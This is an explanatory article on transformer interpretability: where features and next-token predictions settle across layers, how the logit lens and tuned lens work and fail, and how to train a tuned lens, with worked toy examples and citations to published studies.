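# At which layer do features crystallise in a transformer? The logit lens, the tuned lens and the overlap of neuron sets

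## What it means for a feature to crystallise at a layer

A transformer language model predicts text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) by sending vectors of numbers through a stack of layers. Only the last layer's output becomes the prediction. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what the numbers inside a model represent, want to know at which layer a result is already present, such as the word the model will produce or the classification of a sentence as toxic. A result crystallises at a layer when it takes a form there that the later layers leave largely unchanged. This matters in practice because people who monitor a model's internal states for toxicity, truthfulness or deception have to pick a layer to monitor. The layer they identify depends on how they measure "largely unchanged" and what threshold they set, and reasonable measures can disagree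 by about half the depth of the model.

### One token's path through the model

The usual example is GPT-2, a family of decoder-only transformers that OpenAI released in 2019. In a decoder-only transformer, the computation at each token position can use earlier positions but not later ones. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020) describes the largest version, in which each position carries a vector of 1,600 numbers through 48 layers.

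Given the input "The capital of France is", the model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers per vocabulary item, and adds a vector that encodes the token's position. The result for "is" becomes the starting vector at the last position. Each layer then adds its output to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state.

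Each layer adds two things to the stream, the output of attention and then the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, which is how information about "France" can reach the vector at "is". The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and uses a second matrix to bring the list back to the width of the stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and its value is the neuron's activation. GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version, has a stream 768 wide and 3,072 neurons in each layer.

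Number the layers from 0 and write $h_L$ for the output of layer $L$. If $F$ stands for everything that a layer adds, attention and MLP together, the update is

$$h_{L+1} = h_L + F_{L+1}(h_L).$$

After the last layer the model normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 for three candidate tokens become probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole readout in one line:

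$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{\text{last}})),$$

where LN is the final normalisation.

### Features, probes, divergence and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Most researchers assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and that the length of the hidden state along that direction gives the strength of the feature. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explicitly adopt this assumption as a simplification in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. A single neuron is a poor stand-in for a feature because it often responds to several unrelated things.

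Researchers therefore train a separate dictionary of units, many more than the stream has dimensions, and require that only a few be active at once. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector from such units. A transcoder rebuilds what an MLP adds, given what the MLP received:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b.$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $d_i$ is the direction the unit writes to the stream, and $b$ is a constant. Each unit is a sparse feature, and most units have zero activation on any one input.

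A linear probe tests whether a concept is present in a hidden state. The researcher collects labelled examples, such as toxic and harmless sentences, and trains a linear classifier on the hidden states at one layer. The trained probe is a direction $\theta$. Its score on one input is the inner product $\theta \cdot h$, and its accuracy is the share of held-out examples it classifies correctly. Score and accuracy can change differently with depth, partly because the score also scales with the length of the vector $h$.

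Comparing two predictions calls for a measure on probability distributions, and the common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the final output gives "Paris" 0.9 and "the" 0.1, while a middle layer gives each 0.5. The divergence of the final distribution from the middle one is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. In the other direction it is 0.74 bits. Because the value depends on the direction, KL divergence is not a distance, and a curve of KL values across layers does not trace a path through a space. *interpreting GPT* originally described the curve as such a path, then corrected this in an addendum after a reader objected.

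Ablation removes part of a computation to see what depends on it. Zero ablation sets a component to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation replaces it with its value on a different, randomly chosen input. The choice can change the result. For example, a component that always sits between 9.9 and 10.1 carries almost no information about the input, but later layers may rely on it being about 10. Zeroing it could wreck the output and make the component seem informative, while replacing it with its mean would change very little. Belrose and colleagues use mean ablation in their erasure experiments for this reason.

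### Four things that can settle

In the simplest sense, crystallising means that the top-ranked next token, such as "Paris", stays the same from some layer onwards. Reading a prediction from a middle layer requires a technique called a lens. Even this meaning is loose, because the token can stay on top while its probability climbs from 0.4 to 0.9.

A concept can also become linearly readable, and may do so well before it affects any prediction. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked near the middle of the model. At that depth the next-token distributions were still spread over many candidates, so the meaning was available before the model had turned it into a confident prediction. Accuracy then declined in later layers,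 so in the strict sense word meaning never crystallised in this experiment.

A feature can also be said to crystallise at the layer where the units that compute it stop changing. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) used attribution graphs, which list the sparse features that contributed to a chosen result on one prompt, in this case a concept probe's score at a given layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google, the graphs for adjacent layers had little in common at first. By about layers 8 to 12 their overlap had reached roughly 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it stayed there. The toxicity score, however, rose most steeply at layer 22, and most of the feature-level signal that predicted it was already carried by two features in the first layer, one for insults about intelligence and one for expletives and slurs. The same experiments therefore give an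 early, a middle and a late answer to where toxicity crystallises in this model.

The evidence for the middle figure is weaker than for the other two. The overlap curves show one representative prompt per concept, and some of the overlap probably follows from how the graphs are constructed, because a graph that ends at layer 12 also contains contributions from the layers below. The late figure marks where a score rises most steeply, not where it levels off.

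The fourth meaning applies to groups of neurons. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, reports that the last layer of GPT-2 small contains five neurons that almost always fire on the same tokens and together push the output towards function words such as "the" and "and". Balogh searched the other eleven layers, found no similar group, and calls the pattern "terminal crystallization". Individual predictions in the same model do not settle mainly at the last layer. Balogh used a lens to record the first layer at which the correct next token ranked highest. This happened at layer 0 for 6.2% of the tokens tested, at each of layers 7, 8 and 9 for about 6%, and at layer 11 for 3.0%. For 53%, the correct token never ranked highest.

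There is some reason to doubt the claim about the last layer. It comes from one model and one kind of text, and when Balogh ran the automatic search on layer 11 itself, it missed the known group of neurons. The highest overlap it found there was 0.123, against 0.998 for the known group. The search therefore cannot show that the other layers lack such a group. The word "crystallise" also fits awkwardly here, because each layer has its own neurons and there are no layers after the last one that could leave a feature unchanged.

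The four can be compared using an invented example in which a 12-layer model reads "The capital of France is" and a researcher examines the last position.

| What settles | Sign that it has settled | Layer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The concept "this is about geography" | Probe accuracy stays within one point of its maximum | 3 |
| The contributing units | Adjacent layers share at least 90% of them | 6 |
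| The next-token prediction | "Paris" stays on top | 8 |
| A joint role for a group of neurons | The neurons fire together and all suppress function words | 11 |

Nothing forces this order. In Gemma-2-2B the contributing units settled before the steepest rise in the toxicity score, which reverses the first two rows.

### Layers as refinements of a guess

Asking when a prediction settles assumes that the middle of the model already contains one. *interpreting GPT* popularised this idea. On text that began "We train GPT-3, an aut", the middle layers of GPT-2 favoured "oreceptor" as the continuation, and later layers moved to the correct "oregressive". The post concluded that the model forms a rough guess early and improves it over the remaining layers. Belrose and colleagues call this iterative inference and state it more precisely.

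Their argument starts from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss that would result from decoding the hidden state $h$ directly. If each update is small, the loss at the end is approximately the loss at layer $i$ plus one term for every later layer:

$$\mathcal{L}(h_{\text{last}}) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j>i} F_j \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}_j,$$

where $\nabla\mathcal{L}_j$ is the gradient of the loss at the state that enters layer $j$. A layer lowers the total when its update points against the gradient, so training should favour updates that do. Belrose and colleagues checked this on Pythia 6.9B, one of a family of open models for research. At every layer the cosine between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. It never exceeded 0.05 in size. That is far above chance in a space of more than eight million dimensions, but it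 is also small: at a cosine of 0.05, only a quarter of one percent of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The layers do improve the guess, and most of what they write must be something else, possibly material that later layers need.

Deleting layers is another way to test whether neighbouring layers make similar small improvements. If they do, losing one should do little harm. Belrose and colleagues removed the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time and found that only the first was indispensable. Lad and colleagues deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They report that the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, with the worst damage at the first few and last few layers.

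On the rival view, particular components do particular jobs, such as copying a repeated phrase, and a result appears when the right component runs. Lad and colleagues regard how the two views fit together as an open problem. This matters for the idea of crystallising because under gradual refinement the named layer is a point somebody chose within a continuous change, whereas a specialised component could produce a real, abrupt change.

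Neither picture requires the hidden states at different layers to use the same coordinates. As *interpreting GPT* points out, a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes while every layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. The rotations would lose no information, but applying the unembedding matrix to the middle layers would produce nonsense.

Residual connections make a large rotation of the coordinates from one layer to the next unlikely. A layer that adds nothing leaves the coordinates unchanged, so to rotate them it has to learn an addition that cancels the old vector and writes the new one. Weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the weights, also discourages large changes in a single layer. Roughly, a change of size 1 made in one layer adds a penalty of 1, while the same change spread evenly over ten layers adds 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. Elhage and colleagues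 add that whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

This is only a tendency. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of hidden states in Pythia 12B differ more between layers that are further apart, and often change sharply at the last layer.

Whether layers share a basis is a separate question from whether individual coordinates are special, because rotating the entire stream would change the coordinates but leave the layers in agreement with each other. In trained models, some coordinates are special. This is unexpected because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, the model would behave identically if the entire stream were rotated along with every matrix that touches it. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* provisionally attributes the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each dimension separately.

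### What to fix before measuring

The layer at which a feature crystallises depends on whether "feature" means a predicted token, a concept, a set of units or the role of a group. It also depends on the token position being examined. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a concept can be readable at "France" several layers before it is readable at "is". Lad and colleagues probed word meaning at the word itself, and a probe at the end of the sentence might well have peaked at a different layer.

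The layer at which a feature crystallises depends as much on the measure and the threshold as on the model. A probe's score may rise fastest at one layer, first pass a chosen value at another and stop changing after a third. Whether a neuron counts as active also depends on a cut-off. One neuron in Balogh's group counts as active on 70.9% of tokens if the cut-off is 0.1, and on 11.3% if it is 1.0.

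Finally, papers number layers and count states differently, so "layer 12" in one paper can be half a layer or a whole layer away from "layer 12" in another. *interpreting GPT* counts GPT-2's layers from 0 to 47, while *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* starts at 1. The latter uses $h_\ell$ for the vector that leaves layer $\ell$, but Belrose and colleagues use it in their update equation for the vector that enters. The number of available states also varies. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers and runs attention and the MLP in parallel, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) counts 29 states, the embedding and one per layer. When the MLP runs after attention, as in GPT-2, each layer has another state between the two, and including these nearly doubles the count.

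## Reading predictions at every layer with the logit lens

The logit lens applies a transformer's last two operations, the final normalisation and the unembedding, to a hidden state from an intermediate layer. This gives a next-token distribution for that layer over the model's vocabulary. The method needs no training or labelled data, so it is usually what people try first to find where a prediction crystallises. It works well on GPT-2, but on several other model families it gives tokens unrelated to the text. A small mistake in the code can produce similar output on a model where the method would otherwise work.

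### The procedure

For one prompt and one token position, the steps are:

1. Run the model once and store the hidden state after each layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to each stored state.
3. Multiply each normalised state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one logit per vocabulary token.
4. Apply the softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.
5. Check that the distribution for the last layer matches the model's actual output.

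Step 2 always uses the normalisation that precedes the unembedding, rather than those in front of each layer's attention and MLP, as *TriLens* (2026) specifies in its method for detecting hallucinations. Published versions of the formula treat normalisation differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the lens as $W_U h_L$ with no normalisation. *interpreting GPT* normalised the states but skipped the learned scaling of each dimension that normally follows. Dividing a vector by its length changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order, while the learned scaling can change the order too.

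Step 5 is needed because the software makes step 2 easy to get wrong. Many researchers load open models through Hugging Face's transformers library, which returns the hidden states as a list. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes that list for the Qwen2 and Llama families. Entry 0 is the embedding, so entry 1 is the output of layer 0. Only the last entry has already passed through the final normalisation.

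Code that normalises every entry therefore normalises the last state twice. The first version of *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) had this error, and its reconstructed top token matched the model's real one in only 16–88% of cases, depending on the model. Correcting the code raised agreement to 96–100%. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) normalised once, compared the last layer with the real output on every prompt, and found an exact match.

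### Where the formula comes from

Let $N$ be the last layer. Applying the layer update repeatedly gives the final state as the state at layer $L$ plus everything that later layers add. The model's output is then

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h_L + \sum_{k=L+1}^{N} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big)\Big).$$

Belrose and colleagues obtain the logit lens by setting the sum to zero:

$$p_L = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)).$$

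So the lens zero-ablates all later layers at once. Reading layer 12 of the 48-layer GPT-2 discards the output of 35 layers. The model's tolerance for losing a single layer is weak evidence of what happens when 35 are missing. At the last layer there are no later layers to remove, so step 5 should give an exact match.

The lens therefore shares the usual weakness of zero ablation. If the later layers add a vector whose average is far from zero, an intermediate state lacks that average, and the unembedding receives a kind of vector it was not trained on.

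### A worked example

This example uses a model with three layers, a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of three tokens, and omits the normalisation. The rows of the unembedding matrix are the token vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). The hidden state at one position is (0.5, 1) after layer 0, (2, 1) after layer 1 and (4, 1) after layer 2.

The logits at layer 0 are the inner products of (0.5, 1) with the token vectors: 0.5 for A, 1 for B and −1.5 for C. Their exponentials are about 1.65, 2.72 and 0.22, which total 4.59, so the probability of A is 1.65 / 4.59, or 0.36. The same calculation for the other states gives this table, where KL is the divergence of the final distribution from the layer's distribution.

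| Layer | State | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Top token | Rank of A | KL(final ‖ layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 1) | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | B | 2 | 0.81 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 | A | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | (4, 1) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | A | 1 | 0 |

The KL values here are in nats, the unit for KL computed with natural logarithms, which most software uses. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 0.81 nats is about 1.17 bits.

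A is the top token from layer 1 onward. The probabilities keep changing after that, and the last layer still reduces the divergence by 0.17 nats. We need a rule to turn such columns into a single depth, and the section "Turning layer-by-layer predictions into a depth" compares several.

Dividing each state by its root mean square, as many recent models do, would change token A's probabilities to 0.34, 0.64 and 0.71. This normalisation doesn't change the ranking of the tokens at any layer, but the model looks much less confident at the end because the growing length of the vector no longer affects the probabilities. In a real model, a plot of probability or KL made without the normalisation partly tracks the length of the hidden state.

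The example also shows the problem with setting the later layers' contribution to zero. The layers after layer 0 add (3.5, 0) in total. Suppose they add this on every input. The state at layer 0 then already fixes the final answer as A with probability 0.95. The lens still gives B at layer 0, because it leaves out the constant that the later layers always add.

### What to plot, and what each plot hides

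For GPT-2, with 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the full set of readings takes up roughly 10 megabytes per position at four bytes a number, so researchers plot summaries. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual display as a heatmap with layers on one axis and token positions on the other. Each cell contains the most probable token, and its colour shows one further quantity, such as that token's probability.

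The top token is the easiest summary to read but also the crudest, because it leaves out every other candidate. A token that climbs from rank 5,000 to rank 2 doesn't appear until it reaches first place. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B. The token C may enter the top 20 at layer 6 but reach first place only at the last layer, and a plot of top tokens would show only that final step.

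Plotting the rank of the model's final choice fixes this. That choice may be wrong, and its rank doesn't show how far its probability is from the top token's. A token at rank 2 can have a probability of 0.36 against the top token's 0.59, as in the worked example, or 0.001 against 0.99.

A coarser version counts a layer as successful if the model's final choice is among that layer's top few tokens. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applied this test, using the top three tokens, to two models that take speech as input. Qwen2.5-Omni's success rate reached 40% in its middle layers and climbed steadily towards 100% from layer 21. Kimi-Audio's stayed at zero until layer 19 and then rose sharply at layer 21. These rates are averages over a dataset, so 40% could mean that the prediction had settled on two prompts in five, or that the final choice was moving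 in and out of the top three between layers on most prompts.

KL from the final distribution takes in every token and changes smoothly. However, it weights each token by its final probability, so it does not measure where a layer puts its misplaced probability. Suppose a layer gives each token half of its final probability and puts the remaining half on tokens that end near zero. The KL is about 0.69 nats whether that remaining half is on one token or spread over ten thousand, even though the model favours a specific wrong answer in the first case and has barely narrowed down the candidates in the second.

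Entropy, $H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, separates those two cases because it measures how spread out a distribution is. In the worked example it falls from 0.83 nats to 0.61 and then 0.19. It can be computed without the final distribution, but a confident wrong answer can have the same low entropy as a confident right one.

To study a particular word, researchers plot its probability at each layer. Rana used this method to study why models say words that the prompt forbids. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, questions such as what the capital of France is, with and without an instruction not to say "Paris". Up to layer 21, the forbidden word had almost no probability in any condition. The differences appeared in layers 22 to 27. On prompts where the model strongly favoured the word to begin with, the word's probability at the last layer was 0.94 without the instruction and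 0.86 when the model broke the instruction. When the model obeyed, the probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell to 0.22.

Someone who stopped reading those successful cases at layer 25 would have overestimated the model's chance of saying the word. *PatchLens* warns more generally that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. The plot also depends on how the tokenizer splits words. For targets that span several tokens, Rana tracked only the first token, which other words may share.

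The lens can also read what a single component writes to the stream. *TriLens* applies it to the attention output, the MLP output and the full state at each layer, and records the entropy of all three. Normalising a component's output on its own scales up even a tiny contribution, so the reading shows its direction but not its size. Rana kept the size by dividing each component's output by the scale of the final state, then taking its inner product with the target's unembedding vector. On the strongly favoured words, the MLP at layer 27 added 12.4 logits to the target when the model broke the instruction and 9.7 when it obeyed. Attention at the same layer subtracted 0.8 and 1.2 respectively.

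### What the lens found in GPT-2

nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* in 2020. A comment under the post later noted that a paper on BERT, an earlier transformer from Google, had described essentially the same technique a few months before. The main test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, and the model was the 48-layer GPT-2.

The readings tended to begin as nonsense in the first few layers, turn into words of roughly the right type, and then improve, though some of these phases were sometimes absent. After "GPT-3, an", early guesses included "enormous" and "massive", which both fit GPT-3 as descriptions. After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the model eventually settled on a comma, although the correct word was "billion". In most cases, the final top prediction already ranked high by the middle layers, even where it was not yet first.

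nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to resemble the input and the late layers to resemble the output, with a gradual change between them. In GPT-2 the unembedding is the transpose of the embedding matrix, so applying the lens to a token's raw embedding gives back nearly the same token. After a single layer the input token had usually lost its place at the top. Judged by KL from the final distribution, the output of the first layer already looked more like the model's prediction than like its input.

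The addendum weakened this second claim. Because KL is not a distance, nostalgebraist made new plots with the input as the reference. The jump after the first layer was still there, but much smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or low thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. This varied with context, and even the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed very differently across layers. A commenter suggested that the jump remains because an embedding amounts to a prediction from one word alone, and the first layer is the first to bring in the rest of the text.

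In one example, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and the model correctly predicted the second "plasma". The lens ranked the word low until the last few layers, even though copying the earlier phrase would have been enough. nostalgebraist also found that the first "plasma" stayed unusually visible at its own position through the later layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can retrieve them, but noted that the model preserved "G" and "PT" less well in the GPT-3 abstract, though they were also new and unusual there.

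The plasma case shows how much the layer at which a feature crystallises depends on the token position. The word was in the model from the start but reached the position where it was needed only in the late layers.

### Models on which the lens fails

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models, including GPT-Neo, an open family from the research group EleutherAI. According to a comment on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a blog post about how one of these models works, the lens gave decent readings for GPT-2 at various sizes, but for GPT-Neo it gave extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. The readings were slightly better for the larger GPT-Neo models. GPT-Neo is a decoder-only transformer much like GPT-2, so a similar architecture does not guarantee that the lens will be usable.

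Belrose and colleagues found a different failure in BLOOM, a large multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of the layers, the logit lens's top token was often the input token itself. At the position of "France", for example, the lens would return "France" instead of a word that might follow it. In GPT-2, by contrast, the input token stops being the top token almost immediately. In the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, the lens gave the input token very high probability at many layers, so high confidence does not indicate a good reading.

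The 2021 notebook included a variant that keeps the last layer. Instead of discarding all later computation, it passes the intermediate state through layer $N$ and then decodes it:

$$p_L^{\text{ext}} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L + F_N(h_L))).$$

Because the last layer contains attention, the calculation needs the layer-$L$ states of all earlier positions as well as the one of interest. The last layer is included because it may do some conversion that the unembedding relies on. nostalgebraist reported that the variant helped dramatically with some models. Belrose and colleagues called it only partly successful. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The variant's results are also harder to interpret, since some of what appears at layer 10 may have been computed by the last layer.

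*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applies a similar method to Huginn, a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before a final stage of two ordinary transformer blocks. The paper's "coda lens" normalises each intermediate state, passes it through those two blocks, and normalises the result. The paper compares this with the plain logit lens.

The simple formula does not apply to some architectures. The derivation above assumes that layers only add to the stream, which is true when normalisation comes before attention and the MLP. The older post-LN transformer normalises the stream itself after every addition, so the final state is no longer a plain sum. Belrose and colleagues left one OPT model out of their comparison for this reason.

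*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adapts the lens to a post-LN network that plays chess. It sets the later attention and MLP outputs to zero, as before, but keeps the later normalisations without their learned offsets. It then passes the states for all 64 squares to the part of the network that scores moves, which gives a distribution over chess moves at each layer.

#### A missing piece of the output layer

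Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, applied the logit lens to diffusion language models. These models start from masked positions and fill them in over many denoising steps, refining all positions in parallel. For each layer and step, Zhou et al. measured agreement, the share of positions where the layer's top token matched the token in the finished text.

One of the models, MDLM, has 124 million parameters and GPT-2's architecture, but adds a normalisation before the unembedding that depends on the noise level, roughly the share of positions still masked. When Zhou and colleagues multiplied the hidden states directly by the unembedding matrix, agreement never exceeded about 8%. When they used the full output layer and supplied the noise level, agreement reached 87% at the last layer and step.

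They attribute the gap to the noise conditioning. As written, their direct version also omits the ordinary part of the normalisation, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. It does show that "the unembedding" must include everything the model does between its last layer and its logits. How much this matters varies by model. On SEDD, which has the same size, architecture and training data but a different training objective, the direct lens reached 72% and the conditioned lens 86%. On DREAM and LLaDA, two larger models without noise conditioning, the direct lens reached 93% and 100%.

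Zhou and colleagues also conclude that small diffusion models form predictions gradually and large ones abruptly. At the last denoising step, agreement in MDLM was 21% after the first layer, 55% after layer 5, 77% after layer 8 and 87% after layer 11. In DREAM and LLaDA it jumped at layers 22 and 26. However, they used the conditioned lens for MDLM and the direct lens for DREAM and LLaDA. A lens that cannot decode a model's lower layers would produce the same sudden jump, so the difference may be partly due to the choice of lens.

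### Recognising a failed reading

The first check is at the last layer, where the lens should reproduce the model's own output. A mismatch means the code has an error or part of the output layer is missing, as in *On the Tip of the Tongue* and MDLM. Passing this check does not validate the readings from earlier layers. GPT-Neo, for example, passes because the lens at its last layer applies the same computation as the model's output layer.

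For the earlier layers, the most useful test is to run varied prompts and count the different top tokens. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports on a related method, the Jacobian lens, which decodes a state through an estimate of its effect on the model's output. In one configuration it beat the alternatives at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across all prompts, which the summary score did not show. All nine were generic filler and came from a few dimensions of GPT-2's hidden state with abnormally large values. Varied prompts will also expose the BLOOM failure, in which the top token changes from position to position but only repeats the input.

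Rare tokens are another sign that the lens's predictions may be unreliable. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) grouped the lens's top tokens by frequency and found that, in early layers, most were outside the thousand most common. In a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, 98% of tokens are outside that group, so random picks would give a similar result. The study concludes that the lens fails to decode these layers and that its top-ranked tokens there deserve little trust.

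A prediction that appears only near the end is the hardest to interpret. It can mean that the model computes the answer late, as with "plasma", or that the lens cannot read anything earlier. The other tokens help distinguish the two. If the lens shows sensible continuations in the middle layers that differ from the final one, it is probably working. If it shows fragments and odd names there, a late arrival is not evidence of late computation. Rana had independent evidence for a late answer, because replacing activations in layers 20 to 27 changed the forbidden word's probability, while replacing those in the early layers had no effect.

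Where no such support exists, some researchers discard the early readings. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, used only the last ten layers, where pieces of romanised words were visible in the output. It treats even those readings as a sign of what a reader can decode from the state, and does not claim that the model uses that information. Leaving out the early layers avoids nonsensical readings, but the lens then cannot place a crystallisation point earlier than the first layer kept. "Training a tuned lens" describes a learned correction that makes more of the early layers readable, and "Checking that a lens reports what the model computes" covers the measured bias of both lenses.

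## Training a tuned lens

The tuned lens applies a learned affine map to the hidden state before the logit lens. The map multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds an offset. Each layer has its own matrix and offset, together called a translator. Belrose and colleagues developed the method because the logit lens gave unusable readings on models such as GPT-Neo and BLOOM. Training needs only ordinary text and, for small models, at most a few hours of computing. The tuned lens often gives a sensible prediction at layers where the logit lens does not, so a prediction in the same model can seem to crystallise earlier with the tuned lens.

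### Two faults in the logit lens

One fault is the missing average: the logit lens leaves out even what the later layers add on every input.

The other fault is basis drift. The directions that carry a given piece of information change gradually from layer to layer, but the unembedding fits only those used at the final layer. According to the documentation of the method's software, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" between layers.

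To measure drift, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states at each layer of Pythia 12B. This matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. They compared the matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ of two layers using a cosine similarity:

$$\frac{\langle C_1, C_2\rangle_F}{\|C_1\|_F\,\|C_2\|_F}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each factor in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means the matrices are the same up to scale.

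A few coordinates with very high variance can hide the drift. Suppose three independent coordinates have variances of 100, 4 and 1 at one layer and 100, 1 and 4 at another. The similarity is 10,008 / 10,017, or 0.999, although the two smaller variances have swapped places. Without the large coordinate it is 8 / 17, or 0.47. In Pythia 12B, two such outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Once Belrose and colleagues removed them, the smooth drift became visible.

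Outlier dimensions can also distort the logit lens directly. They are spread unevenly across layers, and removing one can badly damage a model's output. If the unembedding relies on an outlier that a layer's states lack, the lens may give poor predictions for that layer even though the states contain the relevant information.

### Adding an offset, then a matrix

An offset corrects the missing average. The lens at layer $L$ adds a learned vector $b_L$ to the state before decoding it:

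$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_L + b_L).$$

In the toy model from the previous section, the logit lens predicted B at layer 0 because it left out the constant (3.5, 0) that the later layers add. Setting $b_0$ to (3.5, 0) turns the state (0.5, 1) into (4, 1), and the tuned lens then gives A a probability of 0.95, the same as in the model's final output. Token A now crystallises at layer 0 instead of layer 1, although the model has not changed.

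The correction also makes a state of (0, 0), which carries no information about the input, decode to A with a probability of 0.97. An early reading from a tuned lens may therefore show a default that the later layers usually supply.

An offset cannot correct a rotation. Suppose the toy model stores the layer-1 state (2, 1) as (−1, 2), and the last layer rotates it back. The logits for A, B and C are now −1, 2 and −1, so the logit lens gives B a probability of 91%. Another input has the state (1, 2), for which B is the right reading, stored as (−2, 1). In both stored vectors, the second coordinate exceeds the first by 3. Any offset changes that gap by the same amount in both, so the lens ranks A and B in the same order for both inputs, which is wrong for one of them.

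A matrix solves the problem. The matrix

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

(unrelated to token A) sends (x, y) to (y, −x). It turns (−1, 2) back into (2, 1), which restores A at 73%, and it turns (−2, 1) back into (1, 2), which gives B. Combining the matrix and the offset gives the full tuned lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_L(h_L) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_L h_L + b_L).$$

A learned matrix can stretch, shrink and mix coordinates as well as rotate them. The tuned lens is trained to give the best prediction that an affine map followed by the model's own output layer can make from the intermediate state. FAR and EleutherAI describe the result more broadly, as the best prediction that can be made from that state, but the tuned lens can miss information that takes a nonlinear step to extract.

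### The training recipe

The model stays frozen, and only the translators change. At each position in the training text, the model produces its final distribution $p$, and each translator learns to reproduce it:

$$\min_{A_L,\,b_L}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_L(h_L))\big].$$

One run of the model supplies the hidden states for every layer. Each translator affects only its own layer's loss, so a poorly trained translator at one layer doesn't affect the readings at other layers.

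Belrose and colleagues start every translator at the identity, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. They use these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Text | Documents joined together and cut into chunks of 2,048 tokens |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Nesterov momentum |
| Steps | 250 |
| Tokens per step | 2¹⁸, or 262,144 |
| Learning rate | 1.0, decaying linearly; 0.25 as the starting value if the lens keeps the model's last layer |
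| Gradient clipping | Maximum norm of 1 |
| Weight decay | 0.001 |

SGD moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient of the loss at each step. Momentum carries over part of the previous movement, and the Nesterov version calculates the gradient at the point this carried-over movement would reach. A separate implementation, coairesearch's *Tuned Lens*, sets the momentum to 0.9. The full run covers about 65.5 million tokens. Few graphics processors (GPUs) can hold 262,144 tokens at once, so the software adds up gradients over several smaller batches before each step.

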